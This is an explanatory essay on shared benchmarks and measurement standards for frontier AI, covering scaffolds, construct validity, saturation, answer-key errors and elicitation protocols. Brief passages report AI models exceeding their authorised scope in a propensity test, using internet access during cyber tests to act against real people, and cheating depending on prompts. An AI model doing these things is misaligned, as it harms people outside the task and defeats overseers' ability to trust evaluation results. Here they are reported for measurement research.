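# Shared benchmarks and measurement standards for frontier AI, and the case for agreeing on them openly

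## What measurement standards for AI are and what depends on them

Measurement standards for AI are shared rules for testing AI models and reporting the results, so that scores from different organisations can be compared. Most current work on these standards concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Companies, governments and outside groups all test these models, mostly in their own ways. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. An evaluation is the whole measurement, including the benchmark, test conditions, scoring, analysis and report.

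A model can get very different scores on the same benchmark under different conditions. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its new model had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The same day, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives two headline scores for the model on the same set of games, 99.9% and 62.7%.

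Nearly all of the gap comes from the scaffold (also called a harness), the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act in repeated steps. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness kept the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The two headline runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts, but this explains little of the gap. At the same maximum effort, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

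OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official scaffold discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion. ARC Prize also tests every company's models through the same minimal interface so that results are comparable, and it thinks a truly general AI should manage under those conditions. It now reports both results, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two harnesses.

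The labels matter because readers mix up scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after the launch was Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. The mixed comparison shows an improvement of 92 points, while the improvement on the Standard harness alone was about 55 points, which is still very large.

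### Four meanings of "standard"

Everyone in that episode used the same benchmark, so a shared benchmark is not enough. People who ask for a measurement standard may mean any of four things.

A common benchmark settles which tasks the model faces and how to mark the answers, which prevents the basic error of comparing scores on different questions, but it leaves the test conditions open. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, looks at four public software packages that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions. Each package used a different prompt, and their default settings for randomness in the model's output ranged from 0 to 1. Such differences hardly mattered on so simple a test. Epoch AI got average scores between 74% and 80% from one model under different settings, and with so few questions that spread could be due to chance. The effect was larger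 on SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes real software over many steps. Changing only the scaffold, the software that runs the model through those steps, moved one model's score by up to 11 points and another's by up to 15. The marking rules can also be less settled than they appear. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, separates what each benchmark's documentation describes from what its released code does, and records a ruling wherever the two are incomplete or disagree.

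A common evaluation protocol goes further by setting out the procedure for a test in writing, including the items, prompts, tools, settings, number of attempts and scoring. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, takes this approach with a harder coding benchmark. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* runs every model in the same plain command-line scaffold rather than the ones their developers built. The scores compare models under those conditions, but they don't show whether the ranking would hold under others.

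Researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks it often affects scores more than the model does. In their SWE-bench Pro data, six leading models fall within 4.9 points of each other in a common scaffold, while one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scores 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own product. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can organise scattered information, found that the scaffold changed scores by less than a point on average, while the spread between models was 27.2 points. Both results can be right, because Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength, and the nine models on *InfoOrgBench* were far apart. A protocol probably matters most when models have similar scores, which is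 also when people argue over a few points.

A common reporting format prescribes which facts testers publish with a score but leaves them free to run the test as they like. These facts might include the scaffold, the number of attempts, or item-level data, meaning the model's response and score on each test item rather than only its average. Zhang and colleagues prefer this kind of disclosure to a single scaffold for everybody. A format lets readers check whether two scores are comparable, though it cannot make them so, and at present readers often cannot check. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 22 of them, some or all of the scores for rival models came from other reports. Only eight reran the rivals under one setup, and eight included a test by a third-party evaluator, an organisation that is neither the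 model's developer nor under its control.

The last kind is the formal standard, a document that a recognised standards body has adopted by its own procedure. Its content could be any of the other three. Adoption adds authority, in that a law or contract can cite the document and an assessor can check a product or organisation against it, which is called conformity assessment. Adoption does not prove that the test is good. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, was wary of moving to this stage. After about a year of testing, it judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for independent evaluations to serve as certification. Official guidance is a milder option. The main American example is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The International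 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of government institutes, has based its own guidance on it.

### What the tests are for

A test's construct is the ability or tendency it is meant to measure, such as skill at finding software flaws. Its construct validity is the degree to which it measures that construct. People can agree on a test much more easily for some constructs than for others.

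Capability tests, which establish what a model can do, are the easier kind of measurement. The AI Security Institute uses sets of questions and "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find a flag hidden in a target computer system. Software can mark these tasks because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. The hard part is capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that the test shows what the model can do at the level the evaluation is concerned with. A low score may only mean that the tester did this badly, which is what OpenAI said about ARC-AGI-3. The institute admits that its own methods are a long way from showing the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model.

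Safety tests also measure propensity and safeguards. Propensity tests look at what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. OpenAI's launch post describes one that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it oversteps its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. To check this, another laboratory would need the same tasks, the same safeguards switched off, and the same view of what counts as overstepping, which is a judgement about how a model ought to behave. Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections hold against attempts to get round them. The results depend on the attacker's skill and patience as well as on the model. Much of this work is red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand, and the institute notes that they usually try each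 scenario only once.

Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with a model's help and without it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of its members' practice, gives the example of novices who work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model. Researchers have to decide who counts as a novice and what the comparison group may use, and companies' definitions of dangerous help don't settle either question. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sets these definitions side by side. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns meaningful help to people with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns the additional expected harm from actors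 with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI. A trial that measures how often novices succeed bears directly on OpenAI's definition, but to apply it to Google DeepMind's, researchers would also have to estimate the harm that follows from success.

Agreement has come furthest on capability, where answers are often checkable and tests are easy to repeat. The AI Security Institute estimates that a round of automated tests takes a few days, while a full round with red teaming and human studies takes several weeks. The Frontier Model Forum limited its report to capabilities, leaving out safeguards and alignment (whether a model's aims fit its developers' intentions). But easy tests are not necessarily the informative ones, and the institute warns against drawing strong claims from automated testing alone.

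### Decisions that rest on scores

Some AI companies have tied their own release decisions to test results. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had become the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders accept or reject them, but tests supply much of the evidence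 for these decisions. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, shows separate sets of evaluations for the High and Critical levels in biology.

Governments also test AI models. UK AISI works with companies to test some models before release. Its American counterpart CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models and developing AI standards, has also published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models after their release. The developer of one of these models, GLM-5.2, placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering benchmark that CAISI had written itself. That benchmark was free of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items or answers and can raise its score. When CAISI evaluated another Chinese model,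 DeepSeek V4, it first reproduced the developer's result on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a fault in its own setup, which was possible because both used the same public benchmark.

Laws have begun to rely on measurement without specifying how to measure. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to "measurable" risk tiers. Neither passage names a benchmark or a protocol, so two companies could both comply and produce results that nobody can compare.

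There is less evidence about purchasing. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists procurement guidelines among the decisions that benchmarks inform, although people designed the benchmarks for research. Microsoft (2026) warned software developers in July that most benchmark scaffolds are minimal and unlike the one a customer will use, so a high score may not carry over. Close scores also give buyers little help. Two leading coding models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in the same week of February 2026, and Lambert observed in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that the tiny differences between their headline results did not show which one to use.

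Public forecasts of AI progress rely on trends in benchmark scores. CAISI estimates from its benchmark results that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by about eight months, and people extend figures like this into predictions about who will be ahead next year. These trends can look very different under different test conditions. OpenAI's launch post described ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, meaning that top models score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. That description is fair for results with the Provider Adapter, but the best score on the Standard harness was 62.7%, which leaves more than a third of the scale for forecasters to track.

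### History to 2024

In the 2010s, academic researchers compared language models on shared test sets that anyone could download. SQuAD, from 2016, tested reading comprehension, and GLUE combined several language tasks. Weidinger and colleagues recall that either would run on a personal laptop within a few hours. There was comparatively little to standardise besides the test sets, since a model took in an item and returned an answer.

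General-purpose models could attempt almost any task, and the wording of the prompt became part of the test. Research groups responded with common test software, such as EleutherAI's evaluation harness and Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). Running HELM once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the researchers use their models for free.

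Scores then began to have consequences. In 2023, METR proposed that companies write down which capabilities would require which protections, and the first such policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. The British institute says its work began in November 2023. Within about a year it had published results for four large language models, tested several others before their release and begun to set up joint testing with the new American institute. It also released its test software, Inspect, for anyone to use. CAISI later used Inspect's built-in agent to run the multi-step tasks in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4.

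## Deciding what a benchmark should measure

Governments and companies want to know whether a model has "dangerous cyber capability", but that term is too broad to test directly. A model might be dangerous because it finds software flaws that experts have missed, or because it can break into a company's network from start to finish without help from its user. A model can lead on one of these abilities and trail on the other, so an evaluator has to decide which one matters before choosing a benchmark.

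There is little dispute about the order of work. *Best Practice*, guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, starts with the reason for the evaluation, then covers defining the construct, and then checking whether the test measures it. Much of its wording matches a checklist in *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues' (2025) review of 445 language-model benchmarks.

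Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to discard papers that clearly didn't qualify, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected the final 445 and answered the same questions about each one: what it claimed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors concluded. One expert judged each paper, and a second person sorted the answers into categories. On 46 papers that two experts reviewed separately, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review's percentages are therefore rough, and they exclude benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

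### From a decision to a construct

Suppose a national cybersecurity agency wants to know whether a new model's release means software makers must patch faster. Skilled attackers will use the model, and they can choose targets and plan the operation themselves, so the agency cares about how well the model finds and exploits flaws. A company deciding whether to offer the same model to the public without restrictions worries about whether the model can carry out an entire attack for a customer who knows nothing about hacking.

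The agency's construct is exploit skill, defined as how often a model solves a self-contained, expert-level security problem when a competent person has already chosen the target and set up the tools. The company's construct is attack autonomy, meaning how often a model completes an intrusion into a realistic corporate network, from first foothold to a set goal, with no human help after the opening instruction. Both are defensible readings of "dangerous cyber capability". OpenAI's Critical threshold has elements of both, because it depends on finding and exploiting unknown flaws without step-by-step guidance.

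Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of benchmark papers defined what they measured, though 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. When people disagree on a definition, Bean and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors at least state what doesn't count. A reasoning benchmark, for example, could exclude the repetition of memorised answers.

The evaluator then lists the construct's parts. The AI Security Institute has 95 narrow cyber tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, they test reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), web exploitation, cryptography, vulnerability research and exploitation. That list is reasonable for exploit skill, but attack autonomy has other parts, such as moving from one machine to the next, keeping track of stolen passwords and recovering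 when a step fails.

The parts are worth scoring separately because a model can do much better on one than on another. In OpenAI's launch figures for Astra, the older GPT-5.6 Sol beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by 78.5% to 70% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. On SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering, Sol leads by 55.9% to 12.5%. A single average for "cyber" would hide how much the gap differs between the two skills. The problem is common, since 61.2% of the benchmarks in the 2025 review had a composite target.

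What a definition leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Both cyber constructs leave out refusals, which belong in safeguard tests, and both leave out tricking employees into handing over passwords. The definition of attack autonomy doesn't cover hiding from defenders who are watching the network. This is a large gap, so the evaluator should state it next to the score.

### Choosing tasks that represent the construct

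A benchmark's items are a sample of all the tasks that would count, and a poor sample spoils the result even when the definition is careful. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% took all their items from readily available data, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. One of their examples is AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it would handle less convenient numbers.

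A fair sample of exploit tasks would cover many kinds of software and flaw, including flaws too recent for the model to have read about. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the older flaws might have appeared in the models' training data, so it built another version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drops don't prove that the models had memorised the older ones. Still, an agency worried about next month's flaws should give the newer set more weight.

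Scoring narrows the choice of tasks further. Fewer than 10% of the reviewed benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer. The Network warns that automated grading leads evaluators to favour what a machine can mark. For example, a cyber test that checks only for a hidden flag gives the same score to a quiet break-in and one that would have set off an alarm. The Network's guidance does not set out to cover agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps. The Network says many of its practices still apply to them, but anyone measuring attack autonomy will also need other guidance.

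The AI Security Institute has tested both kinds of ability on the same two models. On its expert-level narrow tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The order reverses, but a one-run difference is too small to show that Mythos Preview is better at whole attacks. The table adds two invented models to show what a clear reversal would look like.

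| Model | Exploit skill (expert-level tasks solved) | Attack autonomy (whole attacks completed) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, measured | 71.4% | 2 of 10 runs |
| Claude Mythos Preview, measured | 68.6% | 3 of 10 runs |
| Model A, illustrative numbers | 80% | 19% |
| Model B, illustrative numbers | 65% | 52% |

The invented figures for whole attacks assume that Model A gets each step of a 32-step attack right 95% of the time and Model B 98% of the time. If the steps are independent and neither model can retry, A finishes 0.95³² of its attacks, or about 19%, and B finishes 0.98³², or about 52%. Real attacks allow retries, and some steps are much harder than others, but small differences in reliability still compound over a long task. With these numbers, the agency should worry more about A and the company more about B.

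### Comparing the test with outcomes

Even a sensible definition and a fair sample leave open whether the score tracks anything outside the test. One check is to compare it with other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains this with mathematics benchmarks. If several of them measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others, which is convergent validity. Discriminant validity means that the scores also distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities, so they should agree less closely with tests of something else. The simplest way to express both is a latent factor model, which treats each score as the product of a hidden ability and a weight, plus error:

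score of model *i* on benchmark *j* = weight of *j* × ability of *i* + error

If exploit skill and attack autonomy are separate, two hidden abilities should explain the scores of many models clearly better than one does. But newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores on most benchmarks correlate. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that two tests measure the same thing.

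A better check is to compare scores with what models do on real systems. This is feasible for exploit skill, because researchers can run a model on current software and count the flaws that maintainers confirm. OpenAI has some evidence of this kind. During the test on recent vulnerabilities, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts who tested it without production safeguards also found that it could exploit unknown flaws to run code in well-defended browsers. These individual successes confirm that the ability exists, but without a success rate they don't show how closely benchmark scores track it. Attack autonomy is harder to check, because nobody can run the experiment on companies that haven't agreed to it. Evaluators would need volunteers with realistic networks, or reports of real intrusions that record what the model and the human each did.

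Only 53.4% of the papers in the 2025 review gave any evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with treating its scores as a measure of general logical reasoning.

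### What developers choose to highlight

Companies stretch claims in much the same way when they announce models. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5% for only one model. The most popular, AIME 2025, was that year's edition of the no-calculator competition, and it appeared in fewer than half of the announcements analysed. GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, came next.

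Developers also disagree about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI switched its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Benchmark developers can be just as imprecise about what their tests measure. Baack and colleagues examined five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and found that all five distinguish knowledge from reasoning without defining the difference. The tests also cover a narrower range of subjects than the claims about them suggest. GPQA Diamond consists of chemistry, physics and a little biology, and 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions, is mathematics. GPQA was designed for research on how people can supervise models whose answers they can't easily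 check, but it became the most popular benchmark among Western developers.

Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks in announcements mainly to tell a story of progress. Their counts show that a buyer can seldom compare two models from the announcements alone, but they are weaker evidence about motive, since a company with a specialised model has a good reason to report a specialised test. The study also left out model cards, the more technical documents that accompany many releases, and a single author assigned the categories before the others reviewed them. Even so, evaluators shouldn't rely on a company's description of a test. The Network advises them to write down what each candidate benchmark is said to measure, judge how accurate that claim is and, where possible, read the test items.

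### Saturation and faulty items

Even a well-chosen benchmark can stop distinguishing the best models once their scores near the maximum. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, without naming the tier or version. That month, OpenAI published a score of 97.6% for Astra on the hardest tier alone. This matches 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private in that tier, so a better model could solve only one more. The tier still separated weaker models in OpenAI's table, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%.

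Companies keep reporting scores on saturated tests. The same table includes GPQA Diamond, on which six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions out of 198.

Many of FrontierMath's problems also had serious errors. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher, at 42%, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. In the version of 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. When an answer key is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit, so the older scores were probably too low. If Todd's 40% comes from the old version and his 94% from the new one, part of the rise comes from better answer keys rather than better models.

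Humanity's Last Exam shows that an audit can have little effect on whether a benchmark is used. Baack and colleagues recount a July 2025 review by the research organisation FutureHouse, which found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, give or take 3.7 points. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up only about 18% of the exam, so that figure can't be applied to the whole test, but it was reason enough to check the rest. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in 2025 announcements came after the review, and OpenAI was still reporting scores on it in September 2026.

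Checking every item by hand is expensive. A cheaper method from the Stanford AI Lab uses statistics on models' responses to pick out suspicious questions. For instance, if weak models get a question right and strong ones get it wrong, the answer key may be wrong. An AI judge reviews the questions before human experts do. Across nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions the method flagged were flawed.

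Epoch AI's newest mathematics test has no answer key. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. The problems are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and an AI system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. This avoids errors in stored answers, though somebody could still mistranslate a problem into Lean. But the new test measures the ability to settle open questions, while the old one measured the ability to reach known answers, so scores on one can't extend the trend on the other.

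### Who should retire a benchmark, and when

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Between Rigor and Reality* that benchmarks lack the version numbers and out-of-date notices that software libraries have, and that the field has no settled norms for revising or retiring them. They interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks on subjects including mental health, bias and toxicity. Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia.

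Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that models would soon absorb any question he published, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, citing the time, the cost and a lack of incentive. One had put his benchmark on a public site and presented it at a conference, but he never learned whether any developer had adopted it. The participants in industry didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions either. They relied on red teaming, user logs and feedback, which they could keep changing.

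Unlike a test for finding a hidden flag, a safety benchmark also depends on a judgement of what counts as harm. The academic participant found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on this, and he held repeated training sessions and rounds of marking to bring his experts closer together. Another participant thought the disagreement was real and that a benchmark should record it. Ideas of harm also shift over time, so a safety benchmark can go out of date even if no model has been exposed to it.

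We can't tell how common any of this is from five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts and social media. But it's plausible that people don't maintain a test when they can't tell whether anyone uses it. Li and colleagues want standards bodies such as NIST, the American standards institute, to collect information about usage and pass it on. They also want academics and companies to agree on conditions for updating or retiring a benchmark. The conditions they suggest are saturation, a shift in what the concept being measured means, and a systematic difference between the test items and what real users type.

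Someone also has to apply the rules to each benchmark. Maintainers know the items best, and Epoch AI published an embarrassing error rate for its own test. But maintainers have reputations to protect and sometimes funders to please. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Model developers are a worse choice, since they could drop tests they do badly on and keep faulty ones that inflate their scores. Outside reviewers are more promising. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced an auditing scheme, Benchmark Reviews, which is meant to give consistent information about benchmark quality. Epoch AI also builds benchmarks, so somebody else would have to audit those.

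Maintainers and an outside reviewer should probably split the job of deciding when to retire a benchmark. Maintainers could publish the signs for retirement when they release the benchmark, and the reviewer could check for them with each new generation of models. One sign would be that the gap between leading models is smaller than the uncertainty in their scores. Another would be an audited error rate high enough to change the ranking. A benchmark with faulty items needs a corrected version with a new version number, and older models need to be rescored on it. If scores stop tracking real outcomes, correcting the answer key won't help, and the benchmark needs new tasks or a new construct.

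Whoever makes the decision should still judge whether the test suits it, because a benchmark that can no longer distinguish between the best models may still be useful for other purposes. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so the cybersecurity agency can't use that test to tell whether the next model is more dangerous. But the score does show that a current model can turn those known flaws into working attacks, which may be all the agency needs to know before telling software makers to patch faster.

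## Setting test conditions that make scores comparable

Once the cybersecurity agency has chosen its exploit tasks, it has to decide whether to give every model the same prompt, tools and budget, or to adjust these for each model until that model does as well as it can. A ranking from one approach may not hold under the other, so the agency should specify its choice in the evaluation protocol before anyone sees a score.

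### Identical settings or each model's best

The Network distinguishes between how a model generates its outputs and how an evaluator scores them. Scoring should always be the same for every model, because otherwise a gap between two models' scores may only reflect that one was marked more strictly. How far to standardise generation depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

Identical test conditions suit a buyer who has already built a product and wants to know which model to put in it. The candidate models should all run with that product's prompts and tools, and a model that needs a different prompt to do well is a worse fit. Identical conditions also suit anyone tracking progress over time. An agency testing models for safety, however, needs scores close to each model's best. Skilled attackers will adapt their tools to whichever model they use, so a low score from a badly fitting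 prompt is weak evidence of safety.

On its narrow cyber tasks, UK AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The institute uses the results to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Without the limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. Even with it, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks. Using the same limit for every model makes scores comparable and is reasonable for a trend line, but it also lowers the scores, so UK AISI shouldn't treat them as an estimate of what a well-funded attacker could do.

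When testers try to get the best from each model, the score depends on how hard they try. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, for METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). If a rival company offers no such guide, the evaluator may end up comparing the help it received rather than the models. A fair comparison would probably fix the effort instead of the settings, for example by allowing the same staff hours and computing budget for each model.

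Evaluators with enough money can run both kinds of test, as ARC Prize now does. Either way, readers need to know the test conditions. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments should disclose, including the system tested, its tools and scaffold, the elicitation methods and the resources available.

### What each setting does to a score

Epoch AI found that prompt differences hardly mattered on a simple multiple-choice test. They may matter more when a model works over many steps, because the wording can affect which actions the model treats as permitted. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact task instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

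**Scaffold and tools.** Changing the scaffold alone moved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points at the same reasoning effort. Tools can change for reasons unrelated to measurement. UK AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests, since a real attacker would have it, but in a few runs the models used it to act against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened the controls on internet access before resuming, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This was the right decision, but scores from before and after it may no longer be comparable.

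Higher reasoning effort generally raises both the score and the cost, by amounts that differ between subjects. The Network says the trade-off can be especially steep in advanced mathematics. It also wants evaluators to record sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Even at a temperature of zero, the same model can give different answers to the same question, partly because of how the provider groups requests.

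Token budgets have a large measured effect on scores. On two sets of software tasks, UK AISI found that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased success rates by about 25%, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. The gain on mathematics and academic questions was about 22%. Roughly 8% of cyber tasks were solvable only with more than ten million tokens, and some needed 50 million.

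A low token limit distorts results in a predictable direction, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI has a simulated network called The Last Ones that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. There may also be no budget at which a tester can safely stop. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose log-linearly with computing budget, meaning that each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount. The gains hadn't levelled off at the largest budget tested. Because a model's best score depends on the budget, scores at several budgets are more useful than one.

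**Number of attempts.** Evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that a model solves a task at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a 20% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The choice of *k* can also reverse a ranking. Take two invented models that each make five attempts at four tasks:

| Model | Successes on the four tasks, out of 5 each | pass@1 | pass@5 |
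|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 10/20 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |
| D | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6/20 = 30% | 4/4 = 100% |

Model C scores higher on pass@1, which measures how reliably a model succeeds on a single attempt, while Model D scores higher on pass@5, which measures how many tasks a model can solve at least once in five attempts. If a task counted only when most of the five attempts succeeded, C would stay at 50% and D would fall to zero. An attacker who can retry easily and can tell when an exploit has worked would prefer D, so pass@5 is the better measure for the agency. A customer who needs the right answer on the first attempt would prefer C.

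**Hosting provider.** Different companies' versions of the same open-weight model can differ materially in ability. One provider may allow shorter inputs than another, or store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory (quantisation). The Network's remedy is to compare a small trial run with published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. CAISI's check of DeepSeek V4 against the developer's own result served the same purpose.

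**Safeguards.** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two forms of one model, released in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has more permissive ones. A cybersecurity test of Fable would partly measure its safeguards, so an evaluator interested in ability should test Mythos. Both results matter to a company deciding whether its safeguards are good enough for a public release.

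### Finding a model's best performance

Capability elicitation can change a result a great deal. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The process is a series of experiments, and it's easy to do badly. A sound version goes roughly like this:

1. Divide the test items into three sets. As a starting point, the Network suggests 2–5 items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result.
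2. Run the exploration items and read everything the model writes. This should expose basic problems, such as a broken tool or an instruction that the model has misunderstood.
3. Run the tuning set and sort the failures. METR (2024) separates spurious failures, which an evaluator may correct even in the final test, from real ones. A crash in the test software would be spurious. The evaluator should make an honest effort to fix real failures during tuning, but has to accept any that turn up in the final test.
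4. Change the prompt, scaffold or another setting and run the tuning set again. Write down what changed, why, and what it did to the results, including for settings that didn't help.
5. Fix the settings, then run the evaluation set, which nobody should have looked at during tuning.

The items used for tuning mustn't overlap with those used for reporting scores, because the best of many attempts is partly luck. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 items, and the model has a 50% chance of getting each item right with any prompt, the best prompt will score about 63% on average, assuming the results are independent. On fresh items, that prompt will average 50%. The Network calls the failure to keep tuning and reporting separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

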